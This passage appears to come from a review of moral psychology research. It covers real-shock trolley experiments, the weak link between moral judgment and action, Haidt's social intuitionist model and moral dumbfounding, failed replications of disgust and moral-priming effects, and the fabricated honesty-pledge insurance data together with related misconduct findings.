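Bostyn and a larger group later ran the experiment with people who actually got shocked. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024) reports on 438 participants, and an expanded version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, covers 794 in two studies. Each participant met three volunteers with electrodes on their wrists. Two would get a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. The answers participants had given to hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier predicted these choices moderately, according to the research report, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

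Participants acted much the same whether they had to redirect the shock up close or could do it from a distance. This is a problem for Plunkett and Greene's defense, because physical closeness is one difference between the footbridge and switch cases. Colman and colleagues similarly report that in the orphanage studies, more people judged it permissible to click a switch than to drag a child's photo into the path of the threat, but the numbers who did each did not differ significantly. Dragging a photo is a poor substitute for shoving a man, and the shocks were mild. Still, the contrast between the switch and footbridge cases that made trolley problems famous may be stronger in people's judgments than in their behavior.

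After watching the volunteers get the shocks, participants faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain fairly. Bostyn adds that a person's first choice did not predict the second. This is consistent with two-thirds repeating their choice, because if 80 percent choose the same option in each round and the rounds are unrelated, 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 percent, will switch. Other participants reasoned that the pair of volunteers at least had each other for company, or that fate had decided where people sat and they themselves did not want to be responsible for who suffered. A standard trolley problem has no earlier round, so researchers cannot use it to measure how much people care about whose turn it is to suffer.

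### Why people act against their judgments

The gap also appears outside trolley problems. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites a review by Augusto Blasi in which moral judgment and moral action were positively but weakly correlated, although Kohlberg thought that mature moral judgment would itself motivate moral action. *How Can Prosocial Behavior Be Motivated?* cites an estimate that moral judgment explains 10 percent of the variance in moral conduct, a correlation of about 0.32. At least four things could keep the correlation low.

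One reason people act against their moral judgments is weakness of will: they do something while sincerely believing it is wrong. Temptation is the obvious cause, and it is weaker when only imagined. In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues let people earn money by allowing someone else to receive electric shocks. People accepted more harm for money when both were real than when both were hypothetical. But when the researchers described the hypothetical situation in more detail, answers moved closer to real behavior, so some of the gap came from a lack of detail rather than weakness of will.

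People may also want to look fair, even to themselves, without giving up anything to be fair. Daniel Batson, who called this moral hypocrisy, tested it with colleagues in *In a Very Different Voice* (1997). Participants had to assign themselves one of two tasks, one that offered raffle tickets and one that was dull, and give the other to a stranger. The instructions said that most people thought a coin flip was the fairest method, and the researchers provided a coin. Ten of the 20 participants flipped it, and nine of those ten ended up with the better task. Honest flips would produce a result that favorable about 1% of the time. The groups were tiny, but Batson's team found the pattern again in later experiments. It disappeared when participants sat facing a mirror, which presumably made it harder to ignore what they were doing.

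Situations can also keep people from acting on their moral views when they have little to gain. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Batson sent 40 seminary students to another building to give a talk, and on the way each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of those with time to spare, 63 percent offered help, compared with 10 percent of those who believed they were late. The hurried students are unlikely to have had different views about helping the sick. Some may barely have noticed that the man needed help, and so may never have judged that they should stop.

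Finally, many moral judgments are not plans for how to act. People can condemn a politician's lie without having considered what they would do in office. Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, found that people said they would perform sacrifices that they had judged unacceptable. The participants faced no real temptation, so the questions about judgment and choice seem to have measured different things. Researchers can also mistakenly find a gap between judgment and action if they assume that participants share their view of what is wrong. In *Bridging the Divide*, most students regarded plagiarism and unpermitted collaboration as breaches of convention, not morality. A student who holds this view and plagiarizes is not violating their own moral judgment.

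### Ethics professors and ordinary days

Two studies found little evidence that ethics professors behave unusually well, although they should if careful moral judgment improves conduct. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields about matters such as voting, giving to charity, calling their mothers and donating blood. Where possible, they checked the answers against conduct, for instance by sending emails that looked like student queries. Ethicists held somewhat stricter views on some issues, but they did not behave unequivocally better than both other groups on any of them. About six in ten in each group answered the emails. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner later found much the same among 417 professors in German-speaking countries, except that ethicists there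 reported eating less meat.

Studying ethics may still have an effect that these comparisons miss. People who worry about their own conduct may be drawn to the subject, and might have behaved worse without it. Schwitzgebel suspects that most people aim to be about as good as their peers, whatever they conclude about right and wrong. That would explain why stricter moral judgments change their behavior so little.

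For *Morality in Everyday Life* (2014), Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues signaled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their phones five times a day for three days. They asked whether participants had committed, experienced, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. Participants reported one in about 29 percent of responses. Religious and nonreligious people did not differ in how often they reported doing good or bad things. People who had done something good earlier in the day were less likely to report doing so again later, so their conduct varied within a day even though their principles presumably did not. However, the method relies on people noticing and admitting their own misdeeds, and Batson's coin flippers might well have reported that they acted fairly.

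### How strong the link would have to be

Suppose half of a group judges that one ought to do something, and half, not necessarily the same half, does it. If the correlation between judgment and conduct is r, predicting each person's conduct from their judgment will be right with probability (1 + r) / 2. With the correlation of 0.32 reported earlier, that is 66 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing at random. For predictions to be right 90 percent of the time, the correlation would have to be 0.8, far above any reported here.

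Poor measurement explains part of the shortfall. Gawronski and Ng note that many studies used one dilemma and one act, and single observations contain a lot of error. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no measurement error. If the true correlation is 0.5, and the reliabilities are 0.8 for the judgments and 0.3 for a single act, the observed correlation will be 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.24. This is a reason to expect judgments to predict conduct better over many occasions, but it does not make a single act any easier to predict.

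If everyone gave exactly half of what they thought they ought to give to charity, judgment and behavior would correlate perfectly, but everyone would still fall short. Anyone using judgments to forecast how much a population will give, or how many people will intervene, therefore has to check the gap between judgment and behavior as well as the correlation.

Averaging over many acts helps only if those acts reflect a common tendency. Bénabou and colleagues found such a tendency in generosity. The amount people gave in a dictator game correlated at 0.2 to 0.65 with their choices in the other games that pitted their own money against other people's. Choices between good results and principles were largely uncorrelated across games. People who lied to secure a donation were not generally more willing to pay a bribe for one, so there may be no stable "utilitarian" or "deontological" character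 for a questionnaire to measure.

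## Moral intuition and reasoning after the fact

People's moral judgments are a weak guide to what they will do, and the reasons they give for those judgments may be just as weak a guide to how they reached them. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued that someone explaining a moral judgment is usually more like a lawyer building a case for a client than a judge weighing evidence. In his view, people wrongly believe that their reasoning produced the judgment, when the judgment came first.

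### The social intuitionist model

Haidt defines moral reasoning as conscious mental activity that transforms "given information about people in order to reach a moral judgment". The person is aware of at least some of its steps. He defines a moral intuition as "the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgment", including a feeling of good or bad, without any awareness of "having gone through steps of searching, weighing evidence, or inferring a conclusion". Haidt counts both as forms of cognition, so he is not contrasting thought with emotion.

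His social intuitionist model has six links. Suppose Anna and Ben are discussing a colleague who read someone else's diary.

1. **Intuitive judgment:** Anna has an intuition that the colleague did wrong, and this becomes her verdict.
2. **Post-hoc reasoning:** she looks for reasons to support the verdict.
3. **Reasoned persuasion:** she tells Ben her reasons, and they give him a new intuition.
4. **Social persuasion:** Ben's intuition shifts simply because Anna, whom he likes, has condemned the colleague.
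5. **Reasoned judgment:** Anna argues herself into a verdict that goes against her intuition.
6. **Private reflection:** Anna imagines being the colleague and has a new intuition that competes with the first.

Haidt thinks the first four links account for most moral judgment. He expects reasoned judgment to be rare and to occur mainly when the initial intuition is weak. Other people's reasons can change a verdict only through reasoned persuasion, and Haidt suspects that even then they work by triggering new feelings, not by their logic. His example is Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, which used metaphors and images to make white Americans see segregation as unjust.

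The model combines three claims that people often run together:

- Moral verdicts begin as intuitions.
- Reasoning rarely changes them.
- The reasons people give for their verdicts are not what produced them.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. A juror may start from a gut feeling and abandon it after an hour of discussion. Someone who worked out a view on euthanasia years ago may never change it, however much they think about it. A chess master may see the best move at once and then explain quite accurately why it is best.

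Most of Haidt's evidence that intuition comes first is from outside morality. For example, people begin to evaluate words, faces and photographs within a quarter of a second, and their impressions of a stranger after five seconds are almost the same as after much longer observation. He therefore offered his model as a plausible alternative to Kohlberg's approach, not as established fact. The experiments by Bago and De Neys fit the model fairly well, since most people who ended with a utilitarian answer had already given it under time pressure. But a fast verdict can still be a response to reasons, as a chess master's quick judgment of a position is.

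### The argument from moral dumbfounding

The most famous evidence for the model involves a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex while traveling together in France. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They both enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer.

In 2000, Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy presented this story to about 30 students at the University of Virginia, but they never published the study in a journal. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the students also judged a story about cannibalism, and the researchers asked them to drink juice that had touched a sterilized cockroach and to sign away their souls. The researchers included the Heinz dilemma as a contrast because they expected people to reason about it calmly.

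An interviewer challenged whatever reasons the students gave. At first 20 percent said that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32 percent did. Many of the others ran out of reasons but still insisted that it was wrong. Haidt's group called this moral dumbfounding, and it supports an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The students believed that the act was harmless.
2. They had no reason to condemn it other than harm.
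3. They went on condemning it anyway.
4. If reasons had produced their verdict, they would have changed it when the reasons ran out.
5. So reasons did not produce their verdict.

The third premise is true of most of the students, though about one in seven of those who condemned the act at first changed their minds during a single interview.

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) found that the first premise is mostly false. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students accepted that the pair would keep their secret (average rating 83), but not that their relationship would be undamaged (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20).

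The researchers then interviewed 28 other students much as Haidt's group had. Of these, 21 condemned the act, and none changed their verdict, even though the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. Fifteen chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. They looked dumbfounded, yet all 21 said at the end that they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume nobody was harmed.

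Even someone who accepts that nobody was harmed can object to the risk. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, compare Julie and Mark to a drunk driver who gets home safely. In their main experiment, 636 people read either a version in which Julie and Mark are first cousins or a story about a woman who eats flesh from a corpse. Some then read about three ways the act could have caused harm, such as failed contraception, while others read about three neutral ways events could have differed, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. Reading about possible harms raised the average wrongness rating of the cousins' act from 4.57 to 5.04 out of 7 (d = 0.23) and had a similar effect for the other story (d = 0.29).

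This shows that people's verdicts respond to risk, but the effects are small, and people rated both acts as fairly wrong without the reminder. In another of the group's experiments, wrongness ratings for the cousins correlated at 0.61 with perceived risk and at 0.80 with disgust. These correlations can't show whether disgust caused the verdicts, but they are consistent with feelings playing a substantial role.

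The second premise is also weak, because "incest is wrong" is itself a reason. Haidt cannot easily reject that reason, since he had used stories like the one about the flag to argue that morality includes more than harm. In their last study, Royzman's group therefore looked for students who had no reason to condemn Julie and Mark, meaning those who believed both that the pair came to no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if someone gets hurt. Only 14 of 53 students met both conditions, and four of those had condemned the act. After interviews, one of the four still condemned it and could not resolve the inconsistency. The researchers concluded that the rate of dumbfounding was 1 in 53, not significantly different from zero.

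Four of the 14 students (29 percent) condemned the act, compared with about 32 of the other 39 (82 percent), who had reasons to condemn it. But the researchers asked about these reasons four weeks after asking for the verdict, so some students may have believed the act was harmful because they already thought it was wrong.

### Stricter tests and samples outside the West

McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations*, objected that people can agree with a reason without having based their judgment on it. In their example, Pat decides not to go swimming because it is too much effort. When his friend adds that the beach will be crowded, Pat agrees, although the crowd played no part in his decision. They also noted that Royzman's interviewers had confronted the four dumbfounded students with their inconsistencies, which is a form of social pressure.

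McHugh's group ran three online studies. After some counterarguments, participants could say that nothing was wrong with what Julie and Mark did, that it was wrong and they could give a reason, or "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". The researchers counted the last answer as dumbfounding. They then applied two rules for excluding people who had a reason. Royzman's rule excluded anyone who agreed with a reason based on harm or norms. Their own rule excluded people only if they had also given that reason when explaining their verdict in their own words.

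| Study | Dumbfounded, everyone | Dumbfounded, Royzman's rule | Dumbfounded, McHugh's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 110 (18%) | 0 of 14 (0%) | 8 of 52 (15%) |
| 2 | 21 of 111 (19%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 61 (15%) |
| 3 | 88 of 502 (18%) | 9 of 84 (11%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |

Royzman's rule clearly excludes too many people. In the largest study, it excluded 66 of the 125 participants who said there was nothing wrong with the act, on the grounds that they had a reason to condemn it. McHugh's rule probably misses some people it should exclude, since people don't always mention every reason they have. Under either rule, though, more than a tenth of the eligible participants in that study count as dumbfounded.

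The researchers also asked whether boxing and contact sports are wrong, to test whether people who appealed to harm applied the idea consistently. Only one of the 111 participants in the second study mentioned harm, agreed with it as a reason, and applied it to all the other cases. This test is less convincing, because a person can think it reckless to risk a family relationship for fun and still see nothing wrong with rugby.

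McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, found that dumbfounding also occurs outside the West. Of 181 Indian participants, 18 percent were dumbfounded by Julie and Mark and 26 percent by the footbridge case. Of 42 Chinese students, 17 percent were dumbfounded by Julie and Mark and 19 percent by Heinz, which Haidt's group had expected people to reason about. Dumbfounding therefore doesn't seem to depend on immediate revulsion at a taboo, and may just reflect how hard it is to explain a moral verdict to someone who keeps objecting.

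The fourth premise fails even for people who are truly dumbfounded. Someone who believes that the earth goes around the sun may be unable to answer a well-prepared skeptic, but will not and should not give up the belief. They may have forgotten the reasons, or may trust that other people know them. The remaining finding, that a minority of people hold moral verdicts for which they cannot state a reason when asked, counts against the view that moral judgment always takes the form of conscious reasoning. It does not show that reasons played no part in forming those verdicts, let alone most others.

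### Defending answers one never gave

Most people do offer reasons, and Haidt argues that these are often invented. He cites an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, who gave people a placebo and told them it would produce the same symptoms as an electric shock. These participants tolerated four times as much shock as others, apparently because they blamed the pill for their racing hearts. Only a quarter of them said they had thought this. The rest gave other explanations, such as having got used to shocks while building radios as a boy. Haidt's moral example is that young children often say an act is wrong because whoever does it will be punished, but also say that hitting would be wrong even if nobody punished it, so fear of punishment can't have produced their verdict.

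In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) showed that adults can readily explain moral views they have not expressed. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. One statement was that governments should forbid large-scale email surveillance as a means of fighting crime and terrorism. The original versions of two statements were on a slip of paper that stuck to the back of the clipboard when participants turned the page. When participants turned back to explain their answers, those two statements said the opposite, so someone who had strongly opposed surveillance appeared to have strongly supported it.

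Sixty-nine percent of the participants accepted at least one of the two reversals. Independent raters, who did not know the original answers, judged that 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. Even participants with strong opinions, who had originally chosen 1 or 9, missed about a third of the reversals.

This is good evidence that people can produce sincere reasons that had nothing to do with their original answer. It does not show that the reasons they give for their real answers are usually false, because someone who remembers their real reasons well might still improvise when tricked. The finding is also a problem for Haidt because, as Hall and colleagues point out, the reversed answers should have felt wrong if people had strong gut feelings about these issues. Many people may have no settled intuition about surveillance or the other issues,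 and may form a view partly by arguing for it.

### When argument changes the verdict

People resist arguments against their moral views. Stanley and colleagues describe an earlier study of their own in which people rarely changed their answers to moral dilemmas after considering reasons against them, and often became more confident. But this resistance has limits, even in the case of Julie and Mark.

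In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Greene and a colleague gave people one of two arguments defending the siblings. The stronger one was that humans evolved an aversion to incest because it can lead to birth defects, which are not a concern when a couple uses contraception. The weaker one was that the siblings' lovemaking added to the amount of love in the world. When people had to answer right away, the argument they had read made little difference. When they had two minutes to think, those who had read the stronger argument were more accepting of what the siblings did. Both arguments supported the same conclusion, so the difference seems to come from their quality. The result also suggests that private reflection matters more than Haidt supposed.

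Argument can change behavior too. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article, could watch a video, and had a 50-minute group discussion. Afterwards, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group. In campus food receipts for 495 students, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group.

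Haidt could reply that the classes gave students new intuitions, which is how he thinks reasoned persuasion works. In a later study, however, Schwitzgebel's team showed footage of factory farms to only half the students. Opinions shifted about equally in both halves, although the film may have increased the effect on purchases. If persuasion depended mainly on arousing feelings, the students who saw the footage should have changed their opinions more than the others. The model could also become impossible to refute if its defenders count every successful argument as a new intuition.

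David Pizarro and Paul Bloom replied to Haidt in 2003 that intuitions can result from earlier reasoning. A person who decides that eating animals is wrong may at first have to remind herself of the reasons at every meal, but after some years meat may simply disgust her. People can also choose what will shape their intuitions, for instance by visiting a slaughterhouse. Cordelia Fine made a similar argument in 2006, adding that people who are committed to treating others equally can learn to suppress stereotypes automatically. An experimenter who records only the final verdict would miss the earlier reasoning and count the judgment as pure intuition. It is unclear how common such cases are, since people also absorb many moral intuitions from their families and cultures without reasoning about them.

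Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain both the bias and the persuasion by proposing that reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. They argue that people are lazy and one-sided when they produce arguments for their own position but much better at judging other people's arguments, so reasoning works best in groups whose members disagree. They cite a 1998 experiment with a logic puzzle in which students chose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9 percent solved it alone, compared with about three-quarters of the groups. Mercier and Sperber agree with Haidt that individuals reason like lawyers defending a case, but they give good arguments a larger role in changing minds. Moral disputes are harder than the card puzzle, though, because they rarely have an answer that everyone recognizes as correct once someone explains it.

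## Disgust, moral priming and the results that did not replicate

Stanley and colleagues found that disgust at the cousins' affair was correlated with condemning it, but this doesn't show which caused the other. Haidt's social intuitionist model is correct only if feelings cause at least some moral judgments. Researchers favored disgust for testing this because rotten food and dirty toilets can cause it when no one has done anything wrong.

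Three claims about disgust and morality need separate evidence:

- **Elicitation:** wrongdoing causes disgust.
- **Disposition:** people who are easily disgusted condemn more.
- **Amplification:** disgust from an unrelated source makes moral judgments harsher.

Only amplification, in which disgust from an unrelated source makes moral judgments harsher, would show that emotion alone can change a moral judgment. Evidence that wrongdoing causes disgust would not show this, because people may judge an act wrong before they feel disgusted by it. Nor would evidence that easily disgusted people judge more harshly, because something else about them may explain both tendencies.

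### Disgust at wrongdoing and people prone to disgust

The evidence that moral violations elicit disgust is fairly good. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025) combined 78 studies and found a medium-sized effect (g = 0.55, where g is a version of d corrected for small samples). Some of these studies just ask people how disgusted they are, which is a problem because English speakers also say "disgusting" when they are angry. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* points out that calling an immoral act disgusting may also be a metaphor, like saying that it stinks. And some acts, such as sex with a corpse, may be immoral and disgusting for separate reasons.

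People who are more easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgments. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) found a correlation of 0.23 between the two, using data from 72,443 people. The result is solid, but it would account for only about 5 percent of the variation in harshness. The causation may also run the other way, since people who are strict about hygiene and manners will notice more things that disgust them. According to *Reevaluating Moral Disgust*, sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts moral judgments, and disgust sensitivity also predicts evaluations unrelated to morality.

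### Hypnosis, dirty desks and bitter drinks

To test amplification, researchers must induce incidental disgust, which is disgust caused by something unrelated to the act being judged. Wheatley and Haidt (2005) did this with hypnosis in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*. They told 64 highly hypnotizable people that they would feel a sickening pang whenever they read a certain word, "take" for some and "often" for others, and would not remember the instruction. The participants then rated six misdeeds from 0 to 100. Each story had one version with "take" and one with "often", so a congressman either "will take bribes" or "is often bribed".

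Among the 45 who had forgotten the instruction, the average wrongness rating was 73.9 when the story contained their word and 64.7 when it did not. The gap was 24 points for a story about sex between second cousins, but there was no gap for one about a man who ate his dead dog. In a second experiment, with 63 people, the averages were 73.4 and 69.6, a difference that was significant by one statistical test but not by another.

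That experiment also contained the study's most famous story, about a student council representative named Dan who picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. Some participants condemned Dan when their word appeared, and one wrote, "It just seems like he's up to something." This looks like post-hoc reasoning. But the average rating rose only from 2.7 to 14.0 out of 100, so most people still saw little or nothing wrong with Dan's behavior.

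Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment*, induced disgust in a different way in each of four experiments: a bad smell, a filthy workspace, the memory of a disgusting experience and a film clip. Participants made harsher moral judgments in all four, though in the last three the effect depended on how attentive they were to their own bodies.

In 2011, Kendall Eskine and colleagues reported one of the largest effects. They had 57 people judge the six misdeeds from the hypnosis study while they drank a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water. The bitter drink raised wrongness ratings by about 17 points compared with water (d = 1.09). But with only 15 people in the bitter group and 21 in the water group, a difference had to reach a d of about 0.68 to be statistically significant.

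### What larger samples showed

In 2015, Landy and Goodwin combined the results of 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished, in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* The average effect of disgust on moral judgment was small but statistically significant (d = 0.11). An effect of that size would explain about 0.3 percent of the variation in people's judgments, and a simple two-group experiment would need about 1,300 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

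The published experiments found an average effect of 0.17, and the unpublished ones 0.03. Estimates from small studies should scatter evenly around the true effect, but those from the small published studies were mostly too high, as one would expect if studies with weaker results had gone unpublished. A standard correction, called trim and fill, adds imaginary studies until the scatter is symmetrical. It added ten, and the estimate fell to −0.01, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.10. The correction relies on a guess about which studies are missing, so this does not prove that the effect is exactly zero.

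Landy and Goodwin thought even 0.11 was probably too high, because many of the experiments gave participants something to disapprove of as well as something disgusting. Participants seated at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter. The most popular film clip, from *Trainspotting*, shows a drug addict groping through a filthy toilet for his drugs, and viewers may disapprove of him. Unpleasantness in general may also make judgments harsher. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people put a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature, and in their first study the ice water produced the harshest judgments.

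Tastes and smells seemed to work better than pictures or memories, and Schnall, Haidt and colleagues replied to the meta-analysis in an article whose title says that it had confirmed most of their findings. But the case for taste leaned heavily on the bitter drink. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, therefore repeated that experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 participants. These are the average wrongness ratings, with the original figures as Butterfill, in *Moral Intuitions and Emotions*, quotes them:

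| Drink | Original experiment | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter | 78.3 | 70.7 |
| Water | 61.6 | 68.9 |
| Sweet | 59.6 | 71.3 |

Participants did find the bitter drink disgusting, so it worked as intended. In one of the analyses, it made judgments significantly harsher than water did, by about 3 points. This difference was larger among people who had not guessed the hypothesis, who averaged 72.4 with the bitter drink and 67.9 with water. But those who got fruit punch averaged 72.2, so disgust does not explain the difference, because a pleasant drink had nearly the same effect.

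Hypnotized participants had seemed to condemn even Dan, who had done nothing wrong, and Landy and Goodwin found a small effect of disgust on judgments of neutral acts across 13 studies (d = 0.21). *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* reported two later experiments, with 87 and 510 people, that tested this directly. They found no effect on judgments of either neutral or wrong acts.

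Salvo's group reached a more favorable conclusion in 2025, with an average effect of 0.40 across 101 studies. Forty of those studies measured how prone people are to disgust. The other 61, which concerned disgust at the time of judging, averaged 0.30. The group included only peer-reviewed work, which excluded the unpublished studies in which Landy and Goodwin found almost no effect. When a study measured several kinds of moral judgment, the group chose one partly on theoretical grounds. Its tests found no clear sign of publication bias, but the results varied so much between studies that an average is hard to interpret. Landy and Goodwin's estimate is the better guide to amplification, especially now that the replications of the bitter-drink experiment agree with it.

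The best remaining evidence that disgust influences moral judgment comes from reducing it. Tracy, Steckler and Heltzel (2019), in *The physiological basis of psychological disgust and moral judgments*, gave people ginger, which reduces nausea, and found that it softened some of their moral judgments. The disgust in question is a reaction to the act being judged, which could matter even if disgust at a smell in the room does not. Butterfill adds that the theory is about intuitions, whereas the experiments measure considered ratings, and people may correct for an irrelevant feeling before they give a rating. *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025), a review of the debate, still presents several ways to reconcile the conflicting findings.

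### Clean hands and the Ten Commandments

If disgust makes people judge more harshly, cleanliness might make them judge more mildly or feel less guilty. In 2006, Chen-Bo Zhong and Katie Liljenquist reported that 67 percent of people who had recalled something unethical they had done chose an antiseptic wipe over a pencil as a gift, compared with 33 percent of those who had recalled something ethical. In another experiment, everyone recalled a misdeed, and those who then wiped their hands were less likely to volunteer to help a student, as if wiping had eased their guilt. The two experiments had 32 and 45 participants. Brian Earp and colleagues later repeated a related experiment from the same paper, which tested whether copying out a story of wrongdoing makes cleaning products more attractive, and found no effect in samples from Britain, the United States and India.

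Schnall and two colleagues had also reported in 2008 that people who washed their hands after watching the *Trainspotting* clip judged misdeeds more mildly. Landy and Goodwin describe a direct replication by David Johnson, Felix Cheung and Brent Donnellan that found no difference, despite a 99 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Schnall objected that so many of the new participants had given the most extreme ratings that the scale could not register a difference. Yarkoni (2014), in *There is no ceiling effect in Johnson, Cheung, & Donnellan (2014)*, rejected this. Washing is supposed to lower ratings, and ratings at the top of the scale have plenty of room to fall, though the scale could hide a small change in people whose condemnation was stronger than its highest rating could express. Salvo's meta-analysis, otherwise the most favorable to this literature, found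 that the average effect of cleansing tasks on moral judgment was 0.00.

These are examples of moral priming, in which a brief cue that brings cleanliness, religion or honesty to mind is supposed to change what people judge or do. The best-known experiment on behavior is by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely (2008). Participants tried to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school, then solved number puzzles for money. Some could cheat by overstating their score. Among those who could cheat, the Ten Commandments group reported solving 1.45 fewer puzzles than the books group (d = 0.48), according to the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*. The researchers proposed that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, and that a moral reminder makes it harder to do both.

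Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) coordinated 25 replications with 5,786 participants, all following one preregistered plan. In the main analysis, which used 19 of the laboratories, people who recalled the Ten Commandments reported solving 0.11 more puzzles than the others, with a confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. The original study's reduction of 1.45 puzzles is far outside that range.

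The reported effect of incidental disgust on conduct has also failed to replicate. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?* (2020) repeated three experiments that had found more cheating among disgusted people. With 1,239 participants, it found no effect on cheating from any of three ways of causing disgust.

None of these failures is evidence of misconduct, since small samples, flexible analysis and selective publication are enough to explain them.

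### The honesty pledge and the insurance data

The honesty pledge is a different case because some of the data were fabricated. In 2012, Lisa Shu, Mazar, Francesca Gino, Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people are more truthful if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. In one laboratory experiment, 37 percent of those who signed at the top overstated their earnings, compared with 79 percent of those who signed at the bottom. The paper also reported a field experiment in which more than 13,000 customers of a car insurance company stated their current odometer reading, which they had a reason to understate because people who drive less pay less for insurance. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 10 percent more than those who signed at the bottom.

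The idea was cheap to adopt, and governments and companies took an interest. But in 2020 the same five researchers and two colleagues published six new experiments, including a direct replication of a laboratory study, this time with 1,235 people, and found no benefit from signing at the top. They also noticed that in the old insurance data, the cars in one group had traveled about 15,000 miles more on average than the cars in the other before the experiment began. Random assignment of so many customers would almost never produce such a gap by chance.

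The authors posted the insurance data with the new paper, which let other people examine it. In August 2021, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson published an analysis on their blog, Data Colada, based on work with a group of researchers who stayed anonymous. It relied on three main clues:

- **Mileage:** In real data, many people drive moderate distances and a few drive a great deal. In this file, every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. A random number generator with those limits would produce this pattern.
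- **Rounding:** People who copy down an odometer reading often round it, so too many readings should end in 000. The readings from before the experiment showed this. The later ones, which customers had supposedly reported themselves, did not.
- **Fonts:** About half of the earlier readings were in the font Calibri and half in Cambria. Nearly every Calibri entry had a twin in Cambria with a reading up to 1,000 miles higher, as if someone had doubled the file by copying each customer and adding a random number.

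The authors agreed that the data were fraudulent, and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted the paper in September 2021. The clues show that someone fabricated data, but not who did it.

### What institutions and courts have found

Ariely was the author who obtained the file from the insurer. He has denied fabricating the data and said in 2021 that they came from the company. The insurer, The Hartford, told NPR in 2023 that it had supplied data on about 6,000 cars and that someone had later changed the data without its knowledge. The published file covered more than 20,000 cars. In 2024, Ariely said that an inquiry by his employer, Duke University, had found no evidence that he falsified data or knowingly used false data. Duke has not published its findings.

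The allegations against Gino concern different data. A Harvard Business School committee concluded in 2023 that she had committed research misconduct in four papers, including in a laboratory experiment from the honesty-pledge paper. Gino denies ever falsifying data, and she sued Harvard and the three Data Colada bloggers. In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed her defamation claims but let her breach-of-contract claims against Harvard proceed. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025.

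Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist at Tilburg University, admitted in 2011 that he had made up data. Three Dutch university committees found fraud in 55 of his publications, and in 2013 he agreed with prosecutors to do 120 hours of community service. One retracted paper, in *Science*, had claimed that litter and disorder make people discriminate more against minorities.

Marc Hauser, a Harvard psychologist, studied animal minds and human moral judgment. In 2010 Harvard found him responsible for eight instances of scientific misconduct, and he resigned the following year. In 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity found that he had fabricated or falsified data in federally funded research. Hauser neither admitted nor denied misconduct in his settlement with the office, but said he had made mistakes and took responsibility for errors in his laboratory.

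### Which claims lose their support

Hauser's case has little effect on the study of moral judgment, because the federal findings concerned his experiments with monkeys, not his surveys about trolley problems. Stapel's retractions, together with other researchers' failed replications, weaken the broader idea that small cues in people's surroundings strongly shape social behavior. Two of the other three papers in Gino's case reported that inauthenticity and professional networking make people feel morally impure. Journals have retracted both, so they can no longer support a link between cleanliness and morality.

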